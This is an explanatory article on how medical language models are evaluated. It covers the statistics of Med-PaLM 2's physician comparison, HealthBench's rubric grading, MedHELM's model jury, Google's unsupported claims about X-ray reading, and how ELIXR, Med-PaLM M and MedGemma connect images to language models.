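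Each question received three new answers: one from a specialist in the same field as the doctor who had asked it, one from a generalist physician, and one from Med-PaLM 2 using its web-search procedure, chain of retrieval. The physicians had no time limit and could use any reference. One other specialist and 11 other generalists then ranked the three answers to each question by usefulness, without knowing the source of each. A ranking of specialist first, model second and generalist third counts as a win for the specialist over the model and for the model over the generalist.

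| Comparison | Specialist raters | Generalist raters |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the model to the generalist | 65% | About 50% |
| Prefer the specialist to the model | About 60% | About 60% |

With one specialist per question, 65% means 13 of 20. The exact binomial 95% confidence interval is about 41% to 85%. If specialists had no real preference, one side or the other would win by at least 13 to 7 in about 26% of such studies. A statistically significant result would have required at least 15 wins out of 20. With the same 65% on all 66 usable questions, the whole interval would have been above 50%.

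The specialists' lead over the model is just as uncertain, since 60% is 12 of 20 questions, with an interval of about 36% to 81%. The 11 generalists supplied 220 rankings, which makes the result for each question steadier, but another source could still have come out ahead on a different 20 questions.

Singhal and colleagues suggest that highly specialised raters may be needed to tell a good model from a physician, because specialist raters saw a difference between the model's answers and the generalists' answers, while generalist raters did not. That may be right, but the two groups of raters differed by about three questions, and each specialist verdict was one person's preference.

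The raters also never saw the reports that Stanford's team had written. The pilot compared the model with physicians who looked up information, but did not test how it compares with the analysis of patient records that the doctors had asked for.

### What 20 questions can say about harm

Raters also judged whether each answer contained elements "so incorrect as to cause patient harm". Singhal and colleagues counted an answer as harmless if more than 80% of the generalists (at least nine of the 11) judged it harmless. The table gives the number of harmless answers out of 20.

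| Judged harmless by | Med-PaLM 2 | Generalist's answer | Specialist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist rater | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| At least nine of 11 generalists | 16 | 17 | 15 |

The specialist raters flagged three of the model's answers and one of the generalists'. This difference could easily be chance, but the exact confidence interval for the model's rate of harmful answers runs from about 3% to 38%, so the model could also be several times as dangerous as a generalist. In the results section, Singhal and colleagues write that the ratings do not suggest a substantial difference. The abstract makes a stronger claim with the words "as safe as", which would need enough questions to rule out a difference that matters.

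Even a perfect record would have proved little. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability *p*, and raters find no harm in *n* answers. The highest *p* that would still produce such a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small *p* the solution is close to 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 20 answers, it gives a harmful-answer rate of 15%. To show that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, researchers need about 300 answers without any harmful ones, and for 0.1% they need about 3,000.

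The errors that worry hospitals most may well be rare. If one answer in 200 were dangerous, a 20-question test would miss the problem about 90% of the time. Singhal and colleagues describe the study as a pilot demonstration of a more realistic kind of test. It succeeds as a pilot by showing how to collect real questions and find qualified raters, but it provides very little evidence about safety.

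### Points instead of preferences

The pilot would be expensive to scale up because physicians have to read and rank the answers again for every new model. A ranking also doesn't record what was wrong with the losing answer. Two later projects take a different approach. Karan Singhal, first author of the Med-PaLM 2 paper, moved to OpenAI, which released a test called HealthBench in 2025. Nigam Shah, a Stanford co-author, and his team built a collection of tests called MedHELM. Shah told Stanford Medicine (2025) that evaluating models with exam questions "doesn't tell us anything about what matters."

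HealthBench uses rubric grading. A rubric is a list of written criteria for marking an answer, and the procedure works as follows:

1. Physicians read a conversation and write down what a good reply should contain and what it should avoid. They give each criterion points, which are negative for faults.
2. The model under test writes its reply.
3. Another model, the grader, compares the reply with each criterion and marks it as met or not met.
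4. A program adds the points for all criteria that the reply met and divides the sum by the highest possible total.
5. The average over all conversations is the model's score.

An invented rubric for the question about the mother with thyroid tablets and a sore throat might look like this:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the tablets can lower her white blood cells | 7 | Met | Met |
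| Says that she needs a blood test today | 10 | Met | Not met |
| Lists signs that mean she should go straight to hospital | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Asks for the name of the tablets | 3 | Not met | Not met |
| Suggests that the problem can wait | −8 | Not met | Met |

Reply A, the doctor's short answer from the earlier example, earns 17 of 25 possible points, or 68%. Reply B is longer. It mentions the white blood cells and describes when to call an ambulance, but recommends a blood test at her next appointment. It earns 7 + 5 − 8 = 4 points, or 16%. A reader impressed by the extra detail might have preferred B, but the rubric deducts 8 points for the dangerous advice and shows the points gained or lost on each criterion.

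The grader needs less medical knowledge than the physician who wrote the rubric, because it only has to check whether the reply mentions a given point, such as the effect of thyroid drugs on white blood cells.

### HealthBench and its professional version

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 realistic conversations in 49 languages, covering 26 specialties. A conversation can contain several messages, but the tested model writes only the final reply.

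A test of this size can reveal differences that the Stanford pilot would have missed. OpenAI reported error rates in urgent situations of 20.6% for GPT-4o, 3.4% for o3 and 0.4% for the reasoning version of GPT-5. On 20 questions, GPT-4o would almost certainly have made at least one such error. But o3 would have made no such errors about half the time and GPT-5 about 92% of the time, even though o3's error rate was more than eight times as high.

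In 2026, OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, medical writing and research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples come from doctors who deliberately looked for weaknesses in models. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations 3.5 times as often as their natural share. At launch, the scores were:

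| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the internet. ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product with its own search function for medical literature, scored 11 points higher than the same model used outside the product. The best models used outside the product led the physicians by only about four points.

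OpenAI also had doctors try the product in their everyday work before launch. The doctors rated all but about 28 of 6,924 conversations (99.6%) safe and accurate. That is enough data to estimate a small failure rate, at least for failures that a doctor notices while using the tool, but the percentage doesn't distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones.

### MedHELM and its jury of models

*MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers more of what happens in a hospital, including paperwork. It divides medical work into 121 tasks in five categories, a scheme the team developed with 29 clinicians. Most of the team is at Stanford, and several members are at Microsoft. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), combines 37 benchmarks, including MedQA. In other benchmarks, the model has to draft a visit note, assign billing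 codes or decide where to refer a patient.

Thirteen of the MedHELM benchmarks require free-text answers, which GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B mark. Each model gives an answer one to five points for each of accuracy, completeness and clarity, and the final mark is the average of the nine ratings. Unlike HealthBench, MedHELM has no separate list of criteria for each question, so recognising errors depends on the models' medical knowledge.

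To check the jury, the team asked 20 clinicians to mark 56 answers on the same three points, with at least two clinicians per answer. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = (*MS*cases − *MS*error) / *MS*cases

*MS*cases measures how much the marks vary from one answer to another, and *MS*error measures the disagreement that remains between the raters. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the raters disagree as much as the answers differ. The ICC between the jury and the clinicians was 0.47, so the remaining disagreement was about half as large as the variation between answers. The average ICC between pairs of clinicians was 0.43.

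The MedHELM team concludes that the jury can substitute for clinicians, but there is little evidence for this. The table gives the preprint's figures, with 95% intervals in brackets. BERTScore and ROUGE-L are simple programs that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text in meaning and wording, respectively.

| Agreement with clinicians | All 56 answers | 31 visit notes | 25 patient questions |
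|---|---|---|---|
| Jury of models | 0.47 (0.10–0.69) | 0.31 (0–0.67) | 0.63 (0.15–0.83) |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05–0.67) | 0.25 (0–0.64) | 0.67 (0.25–0.85) |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0–0.63) | 0.45 (0–0.73) | 0.34 (0–0.71) |
| Another clinician | 0.43 (0.30–0.59) | 0.46 (0.20–0.95) | 0.52 (0.50–0.53) |

The intervals overlap so widely that the order could be due to chance. On each of the two sets, one of the simple programs agreed with the clinicians more closely than the jury did. The comparison with clinicians also favours the jury, because the team measured the jury's agreement with the average of several clinicians, but each clinician's agreement with other individual clinicians. An average contains less noise, so agreement with it tends to be higher.

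Before calculating agreement, the team also rescaled each rater's marks to remove differences in strictness. This makes sense for ranking answers, but a jury that marked every answer one point too high would still get the same ICC. The ICC therefore can't show whether an answer with a high mark is good enough to use.

Lenient marking may also explain part of the gap in scores between types of work. Models scored 0.74–0.85 on clinical notes and 0.53–0.63 on administration. Bedi and colleagues attribute the higher scores on free-text tasks to the models' strength in natural language, but the two types of work are also marked differently. The jury marks all six note-writing benchmarks and can still give a polished but mediocre note most of the points. Programs check all five administrative benchmarks against a fixed answer, so a wrong referral gets none.

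MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head benchmark comparisons with other models that a model wins or ties. In the journal version, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini tied for first among nine models, each with 66%. By 5 February 2026, GPT-5 led the public leaderboard with 70.3%, ahead of OpenAI's o4-mini with 69.7%, according to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026). The rise from 66% to 70.3% does not measure progress, because a win rate depends on which models are compared. Adding weak models to the list would raise the leader's win rate even if its answers stayed the same.

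### Disputes over the criteria and the graders

A rubric reflects its writers' idea of a good answer. The MedHELM team criticises HealthBench's criteria for rewarding exhaustive, cautious replies. They consider this a useful stress test for a chatbot that advises patients on its own, but argue that a doctor wants an assistant that responds to the situation and can be asked for more. In the thyroid example, a physician who valued brevity might leave the warning signs and the name of the tablets out of the rubric. The highest possible total would then fall from 25 to 17, and the score for the doctor's short reply would rise from 68% to 100%.

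This may help explain why physicians scored only 43.7 on HealthBench Professional. Doctors with unlimited time may have left out much that matters, or the rubrics may require more than a doctor would normally write to a colleague. The total score doesn't show which explanation is right. Unlike a preference vote, though, a rubric puts its assumptions in writing, so other physicians can dispute a particular criterion.

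One remedy is to count only criteria that several physicians support. HealthBench has a "consensus" version whose criteria at least two physicians validated, and a "hard" version with difficult conversations. OpenAI published these scores for some of its older models, in percent:

| Model | Full test | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
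| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |

o3 leads GPT-4o by almost 28 points on the full test but by only four on the consensus criteria. The gap may be smaller there because the consensus criteria cover basic points that every model gets right. Still, most of the improvement on the full test comes from criteria that the benchmark does not require two physicians to agree on. A score of 59.8% does not mean that 59.8% of the answers are acceptable.

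Another objection is that the grader and the tested model may share errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a myth about race and skin thickness, and a grader trained on similar text might accept it as correct. Physician-written criteria protect against this only if a physician listed the myth as a fault; otherwise, the reply loses no points for it. MedHELM is more exposed to this problem because its jurors judge accuracy using what they learned in training.

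The MedHELM team chose jurors from three companies to reduce this risk. They also tried seven three-model juries, which agreed on the best and worst model in 12 of the 13 free-text benchmarks. This agreement is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one company's model, but weaker evidence that the marks are right, because the jurors were all trained on large amounts of text, much of which probably overlaps. All three jurors were also among the nine models being ranked, although none came first and Llama came eighth.

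HealthBench is most often criticized because OpenAI wrote the test, supplied the grader and then reported that its own models scored highest. *Grading Dimensions*, an online review of medical benchmarks, lists this conflict of interest among HealthBench's limitations. It also lists the use of synthetic conversations, the lack of a check for contamination and the lack of a link to patients' outcomes, which only trials in clinics can supply. Google was in a similar position with Med-PaLM 2, since its parent company, Alphabet, funded the study and employed most of the researchers.

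OpenAI replies that its models also lead tests by others, including MedHELM, and that anyone can download HealthBench Professional. Outsiders can also run the original test using Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version for Inspect, the UK government's open-source testing tool. Independent runs are useful even when a developer is honest. According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company corrected the model's HealthBench values on 22 September, 19 days after publication, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly.

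MedHELM is a more independent source than OpenAI, though some of its authors work for Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. A different model, Claude Opus 5.5, led the *Healthcare & Medical Index* in October 2026 with 58 points, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54. The index is run by Artificial Analysis, a company that doesn't develop the leading models. It doesn't use HealthBench, and 40% of its weight comes from tests of office work and of tool use in support and operations. Because it measures something different, its result neither confirms nor refutes OpenAI's.

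Publishing a test lets outsiders check it but raises the risk of contamination. MedHELM keeps 14 of its 37 benchmarks private, partly for this reason and partly to protect patients. Developers can submit a model for the Stanford team to run on the private data, but they have to trust the team's grading because they can't see the questions.

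## What Google said about X-rays and mammograms

All the tests of Med-PaLM 2 described so far used text. Its reputation as a model that can also read medical images goes back to 10 May 2023, when Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, spoke at the company's annual I/O conference. In the text of the talk published by Google (2023), Pichai said the company was "working to add capabilities" so that Med-PaLM 2 could synthesise information from plain films (ordinary X-rays) and mammograms (X-rays of the breast). He then invited listeners to imagine an AI collaborator that helps radiologists interpret medical images and communicate the results. He gave no date or test results for the image features.

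When Matias and Corrado announced Med-PaLM 2 in March, they also described Google's existing image projects, which aimed to detect breast cancer on ultrasound, screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis and plan radiotherapy from CT scans. They presented these as separate from the language model and mentioned no plan to connect the two. In the May talk, Google added the idea of a single system that could look at an image and discuss it.

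Two weeks after the talk, Google research leaders Manyika and Dean (2023) described the plan more cautiously in *Google Research at I/O 2023*, writing that the company was "exploring multimodal capabilities to synthesize inputs like X-rays". A multimodal model takes images or other data as well as text. Their summary does not mention mammograms, and "exploring" is a weaker commitment than "working to add".

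### One broken wrist

Google also shared an example of what it had in mind. MedTech Dive described it as an X-ray with a three-point summary and an "impression", the part of a radiology report that gives the conclusion. The impression was an acute distal radius fracture, a fresh break near the wrist in one of the two forearm bones.

According to the same article, Greg Corrado, a senior research scientist at Google, told the health news outlet STAT that it was now possible to build a system that takes an image, writes a report and answers follow-up questions. "Until this year, this was not on the table," he said. He sounded surprised that engineers could build such a system, but his remark does not indicate how often it would be right.

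One example can't show that either. A program that wrote "acute distal radius fracture" under every wrist X-ray would have passed this demonstration. A program that misread 95% of images would still get a randomly chosen one right 5% of the time, and companies don't usually choose their demonstration images at random.

With the announcement, Google did not publish how many images it had used for testing, where they came from, how many fractures the system missed or how many it reported in healthy bones. A radiologist would need this information to judge the system, and would also want to know how other radiologists did on the same images, which Google did not publish either. Google provided no example for mammograms.

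Follow-up questions would be useful if the answers were reliable. MedTech Dive suggested that such questions could turn a "black box" into a dialogue, because a doctor could question the program's conclusion as if talking to a colleague. But the answers are also generated text and can be wrong. Suppose the program misses a hairline fracture and the doctor asks why it classified the bone as intact. The answer may describe the outer edge of the bone as smooth and unbroken, which sounds like an observation but repeats the mistake. Researchers would have to check the follow-up answers against the image, separately from the report.

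### The "9X" claim

In Google's text, just before turning to images, Pichai said that fine-tuning on medical knowledge "achieved a 9X reduction in inaccurate reasoning when compared to the base model" and brought Med-PaLM 2 close to clinicians who had answered the same questions. Google gave no source for the figure, and neither version of the Med-PaLM 2 paper contains it.

To check the claim, a reader would need physicians' ratings of answers from PaLM 2, the base model, before and after the medical fine-tuning. In the preprint, Singhal and colleagues instead compare Med-PaLM 2 with the older Med-PaLM. The table shows how often physicians saw signs of incorrect reasoning in each model's answers:

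| Questions | Med-PaLM 2 | Med-PaLM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients' questions | 3.8% | 11.4% | 3.0 times |
| Adversarial, all | 3.9% | 20.2% | 5.2 times |
| Adversarial, general topics | 3.0% | 19.8% | 6.6 times |
| Adversarial, health equity | 4.5% | 20.5% | 4.6 times |

None of these reductions reaches nine. The closest on the physicians' rating form is 6.6, for general adversarial questions. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because Med-PaLM 2 differs from Med-PaLM in both its base model and its medical training.

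The other half of Pichai's sentence does fit the published data. Physicians found incorrect reasoning in 3.6% of other physicians' answers to patients' questions, almost the same as the model's 3.8%. If Google took its figure from this set of questions, untuned PaLM 2 must have shown incorrect reasoning in about

9 × 3.8% ≈ 34%

of its answers. That is believable. For the first Med-PaLM, Google did publish a comparison from before and after medical tuning, in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*. Clinicians judged that only 61.9% of the untuned model's answers agreed with scientific consensus, compared with 92.6% after tuning. They rated 29.7% of the untuned answers as potentially harmful, compared with 5.8% afterwards. Both faults became about five times rarer. An untuned model that reasons badly in a third of its answers would not be out of line with those results, although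 they concern an older model and different faults.

Even then, "9X" would be a rough estimate. The 95% confidence interval for Med-PaLM 2's 3.8% runs from 2.1% to 5.7%, so with a base rate of exactly 34%, the reduction could be between about six and 16 times, before allowing for any uncertainty in the base rate.

The 9x figure may therefore be right, but nobody outside Google can check it. It also doesn't apply to X-rays, since the only published ratings of the model's reasoning concern written answers to written questions. Readers of the trade press could easily miss this. Murphy's *Google's latest large language model is poised to give ChatGPT a run* repeated the claim to people who work in medical imaging, under a headline about competition with ChatGPT "in imaging", though it did report that image interpretation was still a hope for the future.

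### Which model is which

Google published research on medical images within three months of the talk, but it used models other than Med-PaLM 2. *Multimodal medical AI* (Corrado and Matias, 2023) summarised three papers on 3 August. One was about predicting asthma from breathing tests. The other two were *ELIXR* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the model of that name, and *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), which introduced Med-PaLM M. These are the two models that people most often confuse with a version of Med-PaLM 2 that reads images.

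| Model | Published | Built on | Tested on | Mammograms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Med-PaLM 2 | Announced March 2023, preprint May 2023 | PaLM 2 | Text | No |
| Med-PaLM M | July 2023 | PaLM-E, which combines the original PaLM with a vision encoder | Text, several kinds of medical image, genomic data | Yes |
| ELIXR | August 2023 | PaLM 2-S, a version of PaLM 2, and a vision encoder for chest X-rays | Chest X-rays with text | No |

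Despite its name, Med-PaLM M is built on the original PaLM rather than on Med-PaLM 2, which uses PaLM 2. ELIXR uses a version of PaLM 2, but Xu and colleagues left that model unchanged and trained only the connection between it and the vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers that another model can use. Med-PaLM 2's medical fine-tuning therefore did not contribute to the results of Med-PaLM M or ELIXR.

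ELIXR comes closest to the planned combination, since it joins an image system to a member of the PaLM 2 family. Its best-known result is an average AUC of 0.850 across 13 findings on chest X-rays, but Xu and colleagues obtained it without using the language model. They used PaLM 2-S for the two tasks most like the work of Pichai's collaborator, answering questions about an X-ray and checking whether a report matches the image. ELIXR was right 58.7% of the time on the first task and 62.5% on the second. It also worked only on chest X-rays, so its results can't support the wrist example.

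No published paper reports a test of Med-PaLM 2 itself on images. The preprint by Singhal and colleagues mentions mammography in a solved example for the MedMCQA prompt, where the question is at what age routine screening starts. The options are 20, 30, 40 and 50, and the explanation gives 40 for a patient in the US. In another example, radiographic studies show compressed nerves in the lower back, and the question is which structure is responsible. Someone has already read the image and described the finding in words. A text model can use that description, but it can't read the image.

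In the January 2025 journal version, Singhal and colleagues mention image input only in the discussion, as an advance in language models since Med-PaLM 2. By then Google had moved its medical image work to Med-Gemini. Google Research's *Advancing medical AI with Med-Gemini* describes these models as fine-tuned versions of Gemini, and *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) covers their use on chest X-rays and other images. Google may have tested an image-reading version of Med-PaLM 2 internally, and the wrist example could have come from it, but Google never published the results.

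### How a plan became a reported ability

Early coverage stayed fairly close to Pichai's words. Becker's Hospital Review wrote that Google "is adding capabilities", that the model would take data from X-rays and mammograms to see whether it could help, and that it was not publicly available.

MedTech Dive went a little further, writing that Google "is giving Med-PaLM 2 the ability" to review X-rays and mammograms and write reports about them. This wording treats the outcome as settled. The article then said that follow-up questions already set Med-PaLM 2 apart from existing image analysis systems. It warned that Google had yet to show that the model worked in healthcare, and noted that IBM's Watson Health had failed to live up to expectations. It also reported that a small group of Google Cloud customers would get "the technology" that summer, but did not specify whether this included images.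 Murphy wrote only that these customers would get Med-PaLM 2.

The most serious mistake appeared after the Med-PaLM M results came out. Futurum Group's *Google Research Introduces Med-PaLM 2 To Improve Health Outcomes*, a note from a technology research and advisory firm, called Med-PaLM 2 "a multimodal biomedical AI" that could process X-rays, MRI and CT scans. It correctly gave the model's exam score as 86.5%. It then credited the same model with three things that belong to Med-PaLM M:

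- training and testing on MultiMedBench, a collection of 14 tasks across text, images and genomics;
- the identification of tuberculosis on chest X-rays without specific training;
- a comparison on 246 chest X-rays in which clinicians preferred the model's reports to radiologists' in up to 40.5% of cases.

Google had published no system that both passed the exam at "expert" level and wrote X-ray reports that clinicians often preferred, but a hospital manager who read the note would have believed that it had. The note also claimed that Med-PaLM 2 offered more accurate insight into complex conditions than a healthcare expert could, which neither model's results support.

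Google's website made it easy to confuse Med-PaLM M with Med-PaLM 2. On its Med-PaLM project page, Google Research describes Med-PaLM M under the heading "Extending Med-PaLM 2 beyond language", although the text below correctly names PaLM-E as the starting point. In the keynote, Pichai had said Google was working to add image capabilities, but the page says Med-PaLM M "can synthesize and communicate information from images like chest X-rays, mammograms, and more". The caption under the accompanying demonstration, though, reads "Example only" and describes the image as an early exploration of Med-PaLM M's future capabilities.

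## How an image is connected to a language model

A language model first replaces each token of text with a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Its later calculations do not require these lists to come from text. If another network can turn an X-ray into lists of the same length, and training has made their contents usable, the language model can process them together with the words of a question.

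That is one way to connect the two. In August 2023, Corrado and Matias described three designs.

### Tool, graft or single model

In the first design, tool use, the language model sends the image to a separate radiology program and writes its answer from the text it gets back. For a chest X-ray that shows fluid around the left lung, that text might be "pleural effusion, left side". A hospital can buy the two programs from different companies and replace either one. Staff can also read every message between them, which helps them trace errors. But the language model receives only the text, so if the patient also has a broken rib and the radiology program doesn't report rib fractures, the answer will leave it out.

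In the second design, grafting, developers take a vision encoder that already works well on X-rays and train a small adapter to convert its output into embeddings for the language model. This takes little computing power, and engineers can test the parts separately. However, people can't read the lists of numbers that pass between the parts, and each new version of the encoder needs a new adapter.

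The third design is a generalist system, a single model trained on every kind of data together. It passes no messages that could lose information and has no adapters to maintain. But training usually costs more, and errors are harder to trace. One encoder also has to process skin photographs, tissue slides and X-rays, so it may handle each worse than a specialised encoder would.

Corrado and Matias left open which design works best. ELIXR is Google's example of grafting, and Med-PaLM M is its generalist.

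### How ELIXR learned from X-rays and reports

Xu and colleagues began with an encoder that Google had previously trained on chest X-rays alone. In the first stage of their project, they trained it further on pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports from hospitals in India and the US. The encoder turned each X-ray into a list of 128 numbers, and a small text network did the same for each report. Training moved the two lists of a matching pair closer together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. This is contrastive training, and the standard formula for its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

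*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

*N* is the number of pairs in a batch, here 64, and *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between X-ray *i* and report *j*, from −1 to 1. The first fraction is the probability that the system would pick the right report for X-ray *i* out of the whole batch, and the second is the probability that it would pick the right X-ray for report *i*. The temperature τ, which Xu and colleagues set to 0.07, magnifies small differences in similarity.

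Suppose an X-ray has a similarity of 0.5 to its own report and 0.3 to each of the other 63. The first fraction is then about 0.22. If training lowers the other similarities to 0.1, the fraction rises to 0.83.

This method's great advantage is that nobody has to label the images, because hospitals already have the reports. One weakness is that two healthy patients may have almost identical reports, but the loss still pushes each patient's X-ray away from the other's report.

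Xu and colleagues also flipped images left to right during this stage, a common way to add variety to training data. Flipping a chest X-ray moves the fluid to the other side but leaves the word "left" in the report, which may have hurt performance. In a search test with three queries that named a side of the body, 11 of the 15 images retrieved after the first stage were good matches, compared with 14 after the second.

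### The adapter

In the second stage, the team froze both the encoder and PaLM 2-S, which means that training left their parameters unchanged. Corrado and Matias wrote that the project fine-tuned neither of them, but for the encoder that is true only of this stage. An X-ray now reaches the language model in four steps:

1. The encoder divides the image into a grid of 40 × 40 positions and describes each with 1,376 numbers. The program condenses the grid to 8 × 8.
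2. A small network called a Q-Former gathers information from the 64 positions, using 32 "queries" that it learned in training.
3. A second small network converts the results into embeddings that fit PaLM 2-S.
4. PaLM 2-S receives these embeddings, followed by the question in words, and writes an answer.

The team first trained the Q-Former without the language model to match X-rays with reports, classify whether a given pair belonged together, and generate report text. Then they connected PaLM 2-S, which predicted the "impression" of each report from the adapter's output. They used the prediction errors to adjust the two small networks and left PaLM 2-S unchanged. All the reports for this stage came from one medical centre in Massachusetts.

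### What ELIXR could and could not do

ELIXR can look for a disease without labelled examples. It compares the X-ray with a phrase for the finding, such as "left pleural effusion", and a phrase for its absence, such as "normal study", then computes a score from the two similarities. With this method, the first-stage system reached a mean AUC of 0.850 over 13 findings, slightly above the 0.838 of CheXzero, an earlier system. But on the five findings that researchers test most often, CheXzero scored higher, at 0.889 against 0.851.

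Researchers call this "zero-shot" classification because the system had no explicit labels, although Xu and colleagues point out that the training reports described the same findings. With labels for about 2,200 images and a simple classifier on top, the second-stage system reached 0.893 on the five findings.

The wording of a search greatly affected the second-stage system's score. It scored 0.83 out of 1 when the team searched for images of "left pneumothorax", air that has leaked around the left lung, and 0.21 when they searched for "pneumothorax" alone.

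Questions about images were harder. ELIXR answered 58.7% correctly on a public set of chest X-ray questions and 54.8% on a second set from the Massachusetts centre. The results vary greatly by type of question:

| Question | Number | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Public set, fixed answers, mostly yes or no | 379 | 69.3% |
| Public set, open answers | 195 | 37.9% |
| Second set, is the finding present? | 148 | 64.5% |
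| Second set, where is it? | 39 | 41.0% |
| Second set, how large or severe, or what type? | 30 | 25.0% |

On the yes-or-no questions, ELIXR correctly answered "yes" 42.6% of the time (sensitivity) and correctly answered "no" 87.8% of the time (specificity). A rival system, MedVInT, did much worse, with 27.9% on the public set. It reached 81.6% after training on that set, but the official split uses the same images in both the training and the test questions, and the figure includes images other than chest X-rays.

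For the last test, the team took 48 X-rays and altered 33 of their reports by swapping left and right, adding a false finding or removing a real one. ELIXR answered 12 standard questions about each image, and Med-PaLM 2 received the answers as text and compared them with the report. This is the only ELIXR result to which Med-PaLM 2 contributed directly, and it did not receive the images. In effect, the test combined two of the designs by using a grafted system as a tool for a text-only model. It had the usual drawback of a tool, since Med-PaLM 2 received only the information about each image that the 12 questions covered.

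The accuracy is 62.5% (30 of 48) in the abstract but 60.4% (29 of 48) in the detailed tables. According to the tables, the system caught 21 of the 33 altered reports and wrongly challenged seven of the 15 correct ones. At these rates, if 20 of every 1,000 reports in a hospital contained such an error, the system would catch about 13 of them and raise more than 450 false alarms. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that clinical use would probably need far fewer false alarms. The system also got only two of the eight pneumothorax cases right, and a pneumothorax can be an emergency.

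### Med-PaLM M: one model for 14 tasks

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* fine-tuned every parameter of PaLM-E, a model Google had developed for robots, on 14 medical tasks with more than a million examples in total. PaLM-E's vision encoder had already learned from about 4 billion images.

Every task had the same form, a prompt followed by a written answer. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the prompt gave the patient's history and six possible diagnoses, and the model had to write the correct diagnosis. Most prompts also included a solved example with a placeholder in place of its image. The model could learn the expected format from the example without having to process a second image.

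The medical training was essential. Before it, the middle-sized PaLM-E had an AUC of 51.48% on five chest X-ray conditions, which is almost pure guessing. Afterwards it had 78.35%. The table compares the three sizes of Med-PaLM M:

| | 12B | 84B | 562B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| Vision encoder, parameters | 4 billion | 22 billion | 22 billion |
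| Chest X-rays, AUC | 76.67% | 78.35% | 79.09% |
| Skin lesions, AUC | 95.57% | 97.27% | 96.08% |
| Tuberculosis, accuracy | 86.96% | 82.60% | 87.68% |
| MedQA, accuracy | 29.22% | 46.11% | 69.68% |

The best earlier specialist system scored 81.27% on the chest X-rays, so the generalist came close but did not catch up.

The two larger versions share the same vision encoder, but the language model in one is almost nine times as large as in the other. With the larger language model, MedQA accuracy rose by more than 23 points, while the AUC rose by 0.7 points on chest X-rays and fell by 1.2 on skin lesions. Results on breast images hardly changed. The team suspects that the encoder limited performance on images, and mentions image resolution as another possible cause.

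Low image resolution is a plausible cause. The team reduced every image to 224 × 224 pixels. On an X-ray that covers 43 cm of the body, each pixel spans about 1.9 mm. The sample report in the team's prompt mentions a faint spot 2 mm across, which would be about one pixel wide. ELIXR's encoder received 1280 × 1280 pixels, so each would span about a third of a millimetre on the same X-ray. Using a larger language model may improve the interpretation of small spots, but it can't restore a spot that disappeared when the image shrank.

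Training on one task helped with another. The team trained a version of the 84B model to write chest X-ray reports but left out the classification task, and it still classified the five conditions with an AUC of 73.88%. The fully trained model had a higher AUC, but this version's F1 was higher, at 43.97% against 36.83%.

The tuberculosis test is limited evidence that Med-PaLM M can recognise a disease the team never trained it to label. The test used 138 chest X-rays, 80 of them normal and 58 with signs of tuberculosis. The largest version got 121 right, or 87.7%, while a specialist system trained on images from the same collection had reached 92.60%. The collection contains no patients with other lung diseases, so a model that could only tell normal from abnormal would do just as well as one that recognised tuberculosis. The paper reports only accuracy, so readers can't tell how many of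 the 17 errors were missed cases. If all of them were, the model overlooked 29% of the patients with signs of tuberculosis.

Med-PaLM M scored 69.68% on MedQA, close to the score of Flan-PaLM, which used the same 540-billion-parameter language model, and far below Med-PaLM 2's 86.5%.

### Med-Gemini and MedGemma

Med-Gemini, from 2024, brought exam knowledge and image reading closer together. Google had trained its base, Gemini, on text and images from the start.

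The downloadable MedGemma models followed in 2025. In July of that year, *MedGemma* (Golden and Pilgrim, 2025) announced new versions that accept images as well as text. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) describes a return to a specialised encoder, MedSigLIP, alongside the general model Gemma 3. Google had trained this encoder on chest X-rays and on skin and eye images, among others. This training seems to have helped, as *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of 15.5–18.1% over plain Gemma 3 in classifying findings on chest X-rays.

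According to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Google froze the MedSigLIP encoder for version 1.5 and trained the language model further, whereas ELIXR had kept the language model fixed throughout. The new version also accepts CT and MRI scans. Because the encoder can take only two-dimensional colour images of 896 × 896 pixels, the program cuts each scan into slices and passes them on in order.

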